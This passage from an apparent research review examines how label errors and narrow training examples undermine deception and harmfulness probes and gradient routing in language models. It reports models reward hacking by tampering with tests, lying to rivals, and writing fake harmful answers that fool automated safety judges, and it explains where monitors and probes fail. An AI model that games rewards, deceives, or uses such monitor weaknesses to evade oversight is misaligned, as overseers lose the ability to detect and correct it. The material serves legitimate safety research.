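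The 60% figure isn't comparable to the 1% or 2% leakage for Spanish, because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict a virology paper from other scientific writing, whereas English stories teach very little Spanish. Roland and colleagues also deliberately allowed some leakage by letting labelled text on the four subjects update the shared parameters half of the time, which improves the modules but makes the separation less complete. In a test on children's stories, raising that share from none to all of the labelled text increased the figure for switched-off subjects from 69% to 89%.

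Roland and colleagues suggest that absorption explains the advantage over filtering, but say they haven't tested this directly. Their label errors were also simple, with half of the labels missing regardless of content and none of the remaining ones wrong.

### Subjects and behaviours

Absorption requires the reserved parameters to respond more strongly than the others to unlabelled examples of the concept. Parameters trained on labelled Spanish will respond to almost any Spanish sentence because Spanish, like biology and virology, has a distinctive vocabulary. But people can deceive in ordinary words on any subject, so parameters trained on labelled investment fraud may respond to honest writing about investments and not to a misleading medical report. Deleting those parameters could then remove some knowledge of finance and leave a model that still deceives patients.

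Cloud and colleagues made an early attempt to confine a behaviour instead of a subject. They trained an agent to move around a grid towards diamonds or ghosts, then switched off the module for ghosts. This worked even when they labelled only 1% of the data, but the network had fewer than 300,000 parameters.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. They added two sets of neurons to a pretrained model, one to keep and one to delete, and held the model's original parameters fixed. When an automatic monitor flagged an attempt as reward hacking, only the deletable set learned from it. Both sets learned from all other attempts. They also trained the model on other tasks with the deletable set switched off. The monitor's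 flags did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by avoiding detection.

In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by editing code, which gave it several ways to cheat, only one of which the monitor recognised. When Ward and colleagues penalised the flagged attempts instead of using routing, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another on about 26% of the puzzles. With routing, it cheated on up to 38% of the puzzles during training. After deletion, it cheated on only 1.6%, down from 4.7% before this training, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly had risen by about 16 percentage points.

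These results are good evidence for the method but not for absorption. The model already had one way to cheat that earned reward, so it hardly explored the kinds that the monitor couldn't recognise, and there were few missed examples to absorb. Ward and colleagues found better evidence in some of the six toy tasks they gave to a model with 135 million parameters. In those tasks, the model kept producing undetected forms of cheating throughout training, and deletion still greatly reduced them.

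They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating. Only a random fifth of the cheating sessions were labeled. When told explicitly to cheat on new tasks, the routed model never did. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with the same added neurons but no routing cheated on about 80%. Without that instruction, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, and routing had no clear advantage. Each result comes from one training run and 99 tasks.

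The fine-tuning experiment reduces one of the doubts about Shilov and colleagues' error grid. Ward and colleagues switched off the deletable set while training the model on a random 1% of the unlabelled sessions, about 44% of which involved cheating. The method therefore worked even though the group of other examples included cheating, at least when that group was very small.

Absorption is only one possible explanation for these results. The model makes its predictions with both sets of neurons active. If the deletable set has already learned to predict cheating, an unlabelled cheating session produces little error, so neither set learns much from it. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests on the toy tasks, the sizes of the corrections differed less clearly between the two sets of neurons than in Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment.

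None of these experiments used labels for deception. Reward hacking is closer to deception than biology is, but easier to label, because a judge can often see from the code whether a model solved the problem or tampered with the test. Deciding whether an answer is deceptive may require knowing what the model believed.

One of the toy tasks also shows how the method can fail. The model answered addition questions and earned extra reward for using unnecessary words such as "indeed" and "actually", only some of which the monitor recognised. Routing worked well in the original setup, but when Ward and colleagues swapped the recognised and missed words, the final model used unnecessary words in about 60% of its answers. The swap reduced the share of such answers that the monitor would have caught at the start of training from about four-fifths to about a fifth. Yet routing succeeded in a similar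 task with questions about household objects, where the monitor also began by catching only a fifth. The share of cases that a labeller catches is therefore not enough to predict whether the method will work. What the deletable neurons learn from the detected cases must also apply to the missed ones, which is doubtful if, for example, a labeller catches outright lies but misses misleading omissions.

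## Errors that follow a pattern

The formulas for random errors don't apply when errors follow a pattern. The same share of wrong labels can then turn the measured direction away from deception, and a short calculation shows how far.

### Two ways to get a tenth of the labels wrong

Suppose half of the developer's texts are deceptive, and a fifth of both the deceptive and the honest texts are role-play. Annotators mark all role-play as deceptive and label everything else correctly. Only the honest role-play is then mislabeled, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the texts.

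Suppose also that deception shifts a text's activations by a vector **d** and role-play shifts them by a vector **r**. The average activation of any group of texts then depends only on what share are deceptive and what share are role-play.

| Annotators' label | Share of all texts | Of these, deceptive | Of these, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | 60% | 83% | 33% |
| "Not deceptive" | 40% | 0% | 0% |

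The difference between the two averages is 0.83**d** + 0.33**r**. If **d** and **r** are equally long and at right angles, this difference points about 22 degrees away from **d**, the deception direction.

With 10% random flips instead, the earlier formula gives a difference of 0.8**d**. Role-play makes up a fifth of both groups, so it cancels out and causes no tilt.

More data removes the random error but not the tilt. The next table gives the typical angle between the measured direction and the true one. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for random errors, with 4,000 independent activations and a distance between the true averages of twice the activations' spread.

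| Number of labels | 10% flipped at random | All role-play marked "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68° | 68° |
| 10,000 | 38° | 41° |
| 100,000 | 14° | 25° |
| 1,000,000 | 5° | 22° |

With 1,000 labels, sampling error hides the difference between the two kinds of mistake. With a million labels, almost all the remaining error in the last column comes from role-play.

A tilt of 22 degrees may be tolerable. Along the tilted direction, honest role-play scores 40% as high as an ordinary lie, so a well-chosen cut-off could still separate many cases of role-play from lies. A probe trained to predict the labels, such as a logistic regression, can do worse because it can learn "deceptive or role-play" exactly, especially with more data. It then gives honest role-play the same score as a lie. On held-back labels from the same annotators, its AUC is 1, while a perfect detector of deception would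 get only 0.92. On correct labels, the probe's AUC is 0.9.

The tilt grows quickly when deception is rare. In this example, the tangent of the angle is the share of role-play divided by the share of deception, or 0.2/0.5. If 1% of texts are deceptive and 1% are role-play, 99% of the labels are right but the tilt is 45 degrees. If role-play rises to 5%, 95% of the labels are right but the tilt is 79 degrees, so the direction mostly represents role-play.

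Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found a similar effect in a simulated drug study. They used labels on 10,000 patient records to estimate how much a new drug increased the risk of a side effect, where the true value was 1.0. Labels from an annotator who was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62, which was closer to the true value than the estimates from two annotators who were about 94% accurate. One of these two missed mostly cases among patients on the new drug, which led to an estimate of 0.37. The other missed mostly cases in the comparison group, which led to an estimate of 1.43.

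### Where the errors fall

A classifier with plenty of data predicts whichever label is most common among similar examples, so errors do the most harm where they outnumber correct labels. If 10% of labels on clear-cut texts are wrong at random, the correct label is still the most common in every group of similar texts. But if the same number of errors all fell in one group containing just under a fifth of the texts, slightly more than half of that group's labels would be wrong. The classifier would then get the whole group wrong, and its error rate would be nearly 20%.

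In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) varied where label errors fell while keeping their overall rate the same. They trained small networks on artificial data, points in a plane belonging to up to ten classes. When errors depended only on the true class, the networks tolerated them up to a threshold, which could be as low as 50% if each class was always mistaken for one particular other class. Errors on the clearest examples, those far from any boundary between classes, were the most damaging and lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Labeling an obviously fictional villain's speech as deceptive is probably an error of this kind.

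The effect was much weaker on photographs. Oyen and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images wrong labels based on visual similarity, then trained networks with several methods designed for noisy labels. One of these, MixUp, trains on blends of two images and their labels. With 20% of the labels wrong and two possible wrong classes for each image, its accuracy was 90.5% when errors depended only on the class and 89.9% when they depended on the image. With 40% wrong, the figures were 86.3% and 78.3%. These errors weren't designed to be the worst possible, so other errors might do more damage at 20%.

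These results seem to conflict with Gu and colleagues' explanation of their yes-or-no tasks, where errors near the boundary did more damage than random ones, but the two comparisons are different. Near a boundary, a few errors can change which label has the majority, but the texts there are ambiguous, so each changed prediction lowers accuracy only slightly. Changing the majority among clear examples takes many more errors, but every changed prediction is plainly wrong. Random errors rarely change the majority in either group.

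Methods designed for random errors also help less when errors follow a pattern. On the artificial data, confident learning improved accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong but had little effect at higher rates. Co-Teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, did worse than ordinary training at those rates. Gu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, such methods usually helped less with their simulated annotators' errors than with random ones.

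### Dialect in toxicity labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a pattern of this kind in the labels crowdworkers had given to two widely used collections of tweets to mark toxic language. One collection had about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. The researchers used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

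The correlation alone doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet isn't inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms. But they give examples of phrases that AAE speakers understand as harmless. Perspective, a public tool for scoring toxicity, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" below 10%.

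A classifier trained on the smaller collection learned the pattern. Among AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it classified 46.3% as offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in the English that the dialect model associated with white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%, probably because annotators had labelled most of them offensive. Even a developer who checked accuracy separately for each dialect would have missed the problem. The false-positive rates are also based on the annotators' labels, so they leave out any harmless tweets that the annotators had labelled offensive.

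To test whether the instructions given to annotators affected their labels, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and some were asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% for workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. The extra context changed the labels, but it may not have made all of them more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers identified as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

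Some later datasets record more about the raters. DICES, for example, includes each rater's demographic information with their votes. Comparing the groups' votes can reveal a bias that only some groups share, but it doesn't show which group is right.

### Learning what the annotator would say

A network could also learn to predict the annotators' judgments, including their blind spots. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this possibility with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence.

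Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and replaces the camera image with a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

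If every training label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the labels perfectly, so the labels can't determine which one training will produce. If people make systematic mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it can reproduce those mistakes and the direct translator can't. More labels from the same people only strengthen the evidence for the simulator. Random mistakes don't favour it, because nothing in the example predicts them.

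A probe for deception could go wrong in the same way. It might learn to detect whether the model is trying to create a false belief, or whether an annotator reading the text would think so. Either probe would catch clumsy lies, but the second would miss lies good enough to fool the annotator, which are the ones a developer most needs to find.

Very few errors might be enough to keep training from producing the direct translator. If a model can learn the direct translator from only 10,000 examples, Christiano and colleagues consider an error rate well below one in 10,000 to be clearly safe. They also discuss needing rates as low as one in a billion. They still regard label errors as the easier part of the problem, and for most of their report they assume perfect labels and look for ways to make training produce the translator.

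Networks can learn to imitate annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning on an individual annotator's past labels and explanations reproduced that person's behaviour much better than prompting did. The students described earlier, which copied their weaker supervisors' mistakes, had learned something similar. Neither result shows that a network will imitate its annotators when a true representation of the concept fits the labels almost as well.

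### Whether the truth is simpler or already present

One reply is that the truth should be easier to learn. A human simulator needs to model everything a person knows and how they reason, while a direct translator only needs to model how the predictor represents a few concepts. Penalising complexity during training should then favour the translator.

Christiano and colleagues answer that how complex it is to simulate a person is fixed, but how complex it is to translate depends on the predictor. If the predictor represented the vault as individual atoms, even finding the diamond could take a complicated calculation. As predictors become larger and less like human thinking, imitation could become simpler than translation. They concede that this example is unrealistic, but they found no upper limit on how complex translation could become.

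Other ways of favouring the translator may have similar weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state to choose randomly among the possibilities a person would consider.

The other reply is that a language model may already represent the truth in a form that a simple probe can read. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to give correct answers when a prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong ones when it contained Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

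They then trained probes on correct labels for Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could have learned either. On Bob's prompts, the best type of probe still mostly found the correct answer, recovering 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones. This is good evidence that a model can still represent the truth when its output is wrong.

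A probe trained on wrong labels may not find the truth. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels, using final-layer activations from Bob's prompts. On hard questions, those probes had an average AUC of 0.53 against the correct answers, little better than guessing. Probes trained on correct labels for the same kind of activations reached about 0.86. So the truth was easy to read from the activations, but the probes trained on wrong labels learned something else.

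Both results come from models that researchers had fine-tuned to make errors following simple rules, and human errors may be harder for a probe to learn. It can also be hard to establish that an ordinary model has a true representation. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), researchers compared probes with language models' own answers and found that the two disagreed mostly where one of them was uncertain. A probe that contradicts the model's answer may therefore be detecting a weak preference rather than stored knowledge.

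A developer could try to avoid the annotators' errors by using no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. On average, the method answered questions 4% more accurately than the models did when asked directly. But other things satisfy the same condition, including Bob's consistent mistakes. When Mallen and colleagues fitted the method to Alice's and Bob's prompts together, it recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, compared with 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions alone.

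A mistaken probe is more dangerous if the developer also trains a model against it, because training against an unreliable lie detector can fail to make the model honest.

### Annotators with different blind spots

Annotators who make different mistakes can reduce a tilt even if none of them is more accurate. In the role-play example, suppose half of the annotators mark all role-play as deceptive, the other half mark all of it as honest, and each text goes to one annotator at random. Then 10% of the labels are still wrong, but role-play is equally common in both labelled groups. The difference between the averages is 0.8**d**, the same as with random errors, so there is no tilt. If the second half instead label role-play correctly, only 5% of the labels are wrong, but the tilt is 10 degrees.

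The opposite biases cancel only in the direction. The labels on role-play still contain no information about which examples are deceptive, so a flexible probe would learn to give all of them a 50% probability of being deceptive.

Different language models could serve as such annotators. Yang and Wang compared models that each scored above 60% on two multiple-choice tests, and any two of them gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. If two models label a text differently, the developer can send it for checking. But models that differ on science questions may still all mistake role-play for deception.

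Statistical corrections that combine several annotators have the same limit. The correction in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) requires annotators' errors to come from inattention rather than from the content of the text. The paper suggests this is more plausible when the labeling rules state clearly how to classify each type of text. A rubric with an explicit rule for role-play could therefore turn some patterned errors into random ones.

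### Relabelling where it matters

Relabelling is much more efficient if the developer knows where the errors are. Suppose the developer in the role-play example has a million texts and can check only 100,000. Checking 100,000 at random reduces the tilt from 22 degrees to 19. Checking 100,000 of the 200,000 role-play texts reduces it to 10 degrees, and checking all 200,000 removes it. Discarding all the role-play would also remove the tilt, without any checking, but the probe would then have no role-play to learn from.

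*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in labels into parts due to the text, the annotator and the circumstances of labelling, which helps in deciding how to check the labels. If the errors come from one annotator, someone else should relabel that person's texts, whereas an ambiguous text may need several more opinions. Comparing labels can't reveal a mistake that every annotator makes.

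Gu and colleagues automated part of this work. They trained a small correction model on the tenth of the examples that had both a checked label and an ordinary one. The model also received information about the annotator, such as past accuracy and typical confusions, and learned to predict the correct label. They then used its predictions to adjust the remaining labels. With moderate or high error rates, this often worked better than ordinary training with the same checked labels, although the gains were smaller on the medical images. The annotators were simulated, however. Checking a tenth of the developer's million texts would also mean 100,000 checks, which is a lot when each one involves testing what a model believes.

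Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the training examples that have the most influence on cases where a truthful reporter and a human simulator would disagree. The developer could then recheck or discard those examples. This could work if the problem comes from a few bad labels, but 100,000 labels with the same error won't look like outliers.

### Examples that separate a concept from its proxy

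The developer can also collect texts that contain only one of deception and role-play, such as honest role-play and lies told in a factual style. Correct labels for these texts fit "deceptive" better than "deceptive or role-play". A few hundred such texts would barely change the average over a million, so the developer could give them more weight in training, or use them only to choose between probes.

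The developer could also remove the influence of role-play from the direction by comparing deceptive with honest texts separately within role-play and within other text, then averaging the two differences. The comparison within role-play needs checked labels, but the ordinary labels would be enough for the comparison within other text. In the example, both differences equal **d**, so their average has no tilt. The role-play difference could still be unreliable if it is calculated from only a few hundred checked texts.

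This approach works only for proxies that someone has thought of. An annotator can write honest dialogue for a villain, and a dialect speaker can supply harmless phrases that outsiders find offensive. To separate deception from "what an annotator would call deceptive", the developer needs lies that annotators can't recognise, with labels that don't depend on their judgement. Mallen and colleagues produced such labels by training a model to give wrong answers in a way they had chosen. But a probe that works on that model may still fail on one that learned to deceive in some other way.

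## Testing whether the representation tracks deception or harmfulness

A probe, a bottleneck concept or a reserved group of parameters meant to track deception may instead respond to role-play, or to something else that often accompanies deception. Checking this requires labelled test examples, and if some of those labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will get a lower score.

### What wrong test labels do to a score

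If the label errors are random, the earlier formula for a probe's AUC on held-back noisy labels applies to any test set. When 10% of the labels in each labelled group are wrong, the measured AUC is 0.8 times the true AUC plus 0.1, so a perfect probe scores 0.90 and a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 scores 0.86. The developer can reverse the calculation to estimate the true AUC, which is 0.875 for a measured AUC of 0.80.

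If a probe scored 0.97 on the same labels, the correction would give 1.09, which is impossible. Unless the audit overestimated the error rates, a score well above 0.90 means the probe predicts some of the errors, so the errors must follow a pattern. In the earlier role-play example, a probe for "deceptive or role-play" scored higher than a perfect deception detector on the annotators' labels.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Gemma 3 models factual questions under two system prompts, one requesting honest answers and the other false ones, and labelled every answer under the second prompt "deceptive". But 29% to 41% of those answers were correct despite the instruction, so they may not have been lies. If they weren't, a perfect lie detector would have had an AUC of only 0.80 to 0.86 against these labels, whereas Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998. In the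 two model sizes where Kumar checked, the probes flagged the correct answers as reliably as the false ones, so they were probably detecting the prompt. Kumar suggests that such a probe could still reveal that a model has been told to deceive, but it can't be used to determine whether the model lied.

Harmfulness labels can have the same problem. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told more than 80 models to answer dangerous requests with text that looked harmful but was deliberately useless. One model described how to make two chemicals that don't exist. These fakes fooled all the automated judges tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. If a developer used such a judge to label a test set, a probe that detects dangerous-sounding answers would score higher than one that detects actual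 danger.

### Building and sizing a trusted test set

One way to get trustworthy labels for deception is to use questions that the model is known to be able to answer. Panfilov and colleagues first gave models harmless versions of school mathematics problems and kept the ones that each model solved. They then reworded those problems around harmful topics and added a system prompt telling the model to deceive. A wrong answer was very probably deliberate, so no one had to judge the model's intentions from its wording.

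von Klinski and colleagues used a similar approach for their role-play test. They kept a question only if all three of their models answered it correctly as the default assistant and clearly contradicted the truth in character. This left 1,486 questions across 15 characters, including an astrologer and a medieval physician. The prompt gave away the label, however, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt. They therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the same character prompt.

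The number of deceptive answers usually limits how precisely a test can measure AUC. The next table applies Hanley and McNeil's standard 1982 approximation to a probe with an AUC of 0.90.

| Deceptive answers | Honest answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | ±0.128 |
| 50 | 50 | ±0.063 |
| 200 | 200 | ±0.031 |
| 200 | 2,000 | ±0.029 |
| 500 | 500 | ±0.020 |

The random sample of 1,000 answers in the first row is almost useless when 1% of answers are deceptive, because it contains only about 10 deceptive answers. The developer must therefore look for deceptive answers deliberately. Using the probe itself to find them would leave out the deceptive answers that the probe misses. Several answers to the same question provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions.

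Extra honest answers barely improve the AUC estimate, but the developer needs them to measure false alarms. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would flag about two of 200, with a likely range of zero to five, and about 20 of 2,000, with a likely range of 12 to 29.

Mistakes in the trusted set still limit what the test can measure. If 2% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, a perfect probe scores 0.98, so the test can't reliably distinguish a very good probe from a perfect one.

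### When the truth and the instruction coincide

Much of the optimism about deception probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). In one of its training sets, a model states the same facts under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be dishonest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on such contrasting instructions and tested on held-out cases of strategic deception. Those scores are good evidence that the probes detect something useful beyond their training examples. But the instruction perfectly predicts the label in such training data, so a probe could learn to recognise the instruction instead of the deception.

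Jayabahu designed a game to test whether the representation tracks deception or harmfulness. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model earns a reward for giving allies the correct bit and giving rivals the wrong one. After this training, a Gemma-2-9B model lied to rivals every time.

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either one. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit. The result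 was the same in three separately trained models.

An AUC of 0.006 means that the probe ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The mixed probe found the truth in the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the truth was hidden or lost in the model, though a researcher could easily read it that way. The training labels were correct, so the problem was that the examples were too narrow in range. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. But too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, not 0.

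The prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe might have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe again reached 1.000, but only in later layers, which suggests that it wasn't reading a copy. However, this model lied because it was instructed to, and in one run it did so only about half the time. Training with rewards never produced a model that lied reliably in this version.

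Ordinary validation may not reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the system prompt and compared one fixed probe with probes retrained for each version. For one version, both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations, but on rival conversations the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe scored 0.080.

### Eight earlier probes on role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues' study covers more varied text. They retrained eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and tested them on answers given in character. They also wrote three tests that separate truth from a likely proxy:

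- Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one.
- The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks that instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives the AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes and for the researchers' own.

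| What the probe was trained on | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Improbable truth | Character's belief | Truth breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
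| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows are probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The score of the probe in the second row fell from 0.86 to 0.44 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Much of its apparent success may therefore have come from the prompt. In the last test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5. The exception used a single question about whether the model was being deceptive, and it ranked answers backwards in some of the other tests.

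The likely fault is again that the labels were correct but the examples were too narrow. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts, including some for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The probe succeeded on the same models, so the information was in the activations. Its perfect scores on the three proxy tests are weak evidence, because the researchers chose its training data to remove those proxies. The role-play result is more convincing because the training data contained no characters, though it did contain instructions favouring a false answer.

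A probe that passes the three proxy tests can still fail on others. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three but had an AUC of only 0.17 when true and false role-play answers followed the same prompt. Results also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies, so a probe that correctly tracked strategic deception could fail their role-play test.

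### Changes of style and wording

Kumar also tested probes on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. When he trained the probes only on ordinary answers to his factual questions, their average AUC across the styles was 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 27-billion-parameter model. When he added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUC on the other four was 0.979 and 0.983, respectively.

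Kumar's figures only partly support his conclusion that narrow training data caused the whole failure. In the second experiment, probes trained without extra styles averaged 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so adding styles raised the average by only about 0.06. For the larger model, Kumar had also switched to a different layer, which probably explains most of the improvement from 0.49. The probes seem to detect the deceptive prompt, so training on varied styles may only have made that detection more reliable.

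The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on the instructed lies had an AUC of 0.15 on examples from MASK. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new data didn't help on average. Kumar infers that the model represents different kinds of deception differently. But the probes would also transfer poorly if each had learned a shortcut specific to its own dataset, so the cause could be either the representation or the examples.

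A researcher can distinguish these causes by training a new probe on the changed texts. If the new probe works, the old probe's examples were too narrow. If it fails despite correct labels and enough data, the model may not represent the concept well in those texts. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this for the truth of statements. They added typos, rearranged word order and translated the text, then trained and tested over 2,000 probes on ten models. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as the wording became less probable under the model, for both linear and nonlinear probes.

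Haller and colleagues attribute the fall in AUC to the model's representation. Their evidence is better than the other studies' because they trained each probe on the kind of text they tested it on. The AUC also fell about as quickly on questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test. But heavy typos and machine translation may destroy some of the meaning, which no probe could recover. The study also tested whether probes could detect true statements, not whether they could detect deception by the model. Deception could be easier or harder to detect than truth in oddly worded text.

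Earlier researchers found that truth probes failed on negated statements, but Haller and colleagues' non-linear probe worked about as well when they trained it on negated statements. The earlier failure therefore seems to have come from the training examples.

A probe can also work on new subjects but fail when questions are reworded. The probes in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* distinguished models trained on correct answers from models trained on wrong ones, with AUCs of almost 1.000. On exam questions in new subjects, the AUC stayed above 0.99 in four of the five models. On reworded versions of the original type of question, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five. The study didn't train new probes on the reworded questions, so the drop could come from either the probes' narrow training examples or the representation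 itself.

In a control experiment from the same study, probes could almost perfectly tell apart two copies of a model that had been fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe that compares an honest model with a dishonest one may therefore partly detect differences in fine-tuning.

### Harmful requests and harmful-sounding ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran comparable tests on harmfulness probes in seven models. They trained each probe on ordinary instructions and one collection of malicious questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

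They then replaced the harmful content in malicious requests but kept the sentence structure, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

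These failures probably again came from too narrow a set of examples. Wrong labels don't explain them. The malicious collections had their own phrasing and vocabulary, and even a simple classifier based on word counts was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar sources. But Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, not AUC. A probe that flags few malicious requests in a new collection might still rank them above harmless ones, in which case a lower cut-off would help.

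David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured the ranking and used broader training data. They left each of 13 collections of harmful and harmless inputs out of training in turn. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on one unseen collection, HarmBench, was 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when they added a short instruction to classify the request and took the activations from the end of that instruction. Across three models, the instruction raised the AUC in 22 of 27 comparisons.

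In the two models with clear gains, asking the model to sort requests into undefined categories "A" and "B" worked about as well on average as asking it to sort them into "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, therefore don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. They also cite an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers' AUCs were 8 to 16 points lower on unseen collections than on familiar ones.

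Both studies tested requests, not answers. A probe for harmful answers also needs to distinguish real instructions from the useless ones that Panfilov and colleagues collected. Testing this would require experts who can tell when instructions name a chemical that doesn't exist.

### Changing the representation

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information that a dishonesty probe detects. They trained the probe in much the same way as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then added its direction to the activations of QwQ-32B while the model worked on mathematics problems with instructions to deceive. The share of deliberately wrong answers ranged from 5% to 96%, depending on the sign and strength of the change.

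The fall to 5% is more informative than the rise to 96%, because almost any large disturbance can make a model fail at mathematics, but few would restore the correct answers. However, the direction might control whether the model follows its instructions, and ignoring an instruction to deceive would also produce correct answers. This is a serious possibility given the way similar probes performed when telling the truth meant disobeying an instruction.

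Panfilov and colleagues also trained a model to give wrong answers to harmful mathematics problems without instructing it to deceive, and their probe still distinguished its wrong answers from its correct ones. This makes it less likely that the probe only detects an instruction to deceive, but they don't report steering this model.

The best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the best direction for changing it, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that a probe detects the wrong concept. In one of Jayabahu's models, when the secret bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 37% to 52% as the activations were moved along the mixed probe's direction. It ranged from 16% to 93% with the direction from the probe trained only on allies, although that probe was much worse at detecting the truth.

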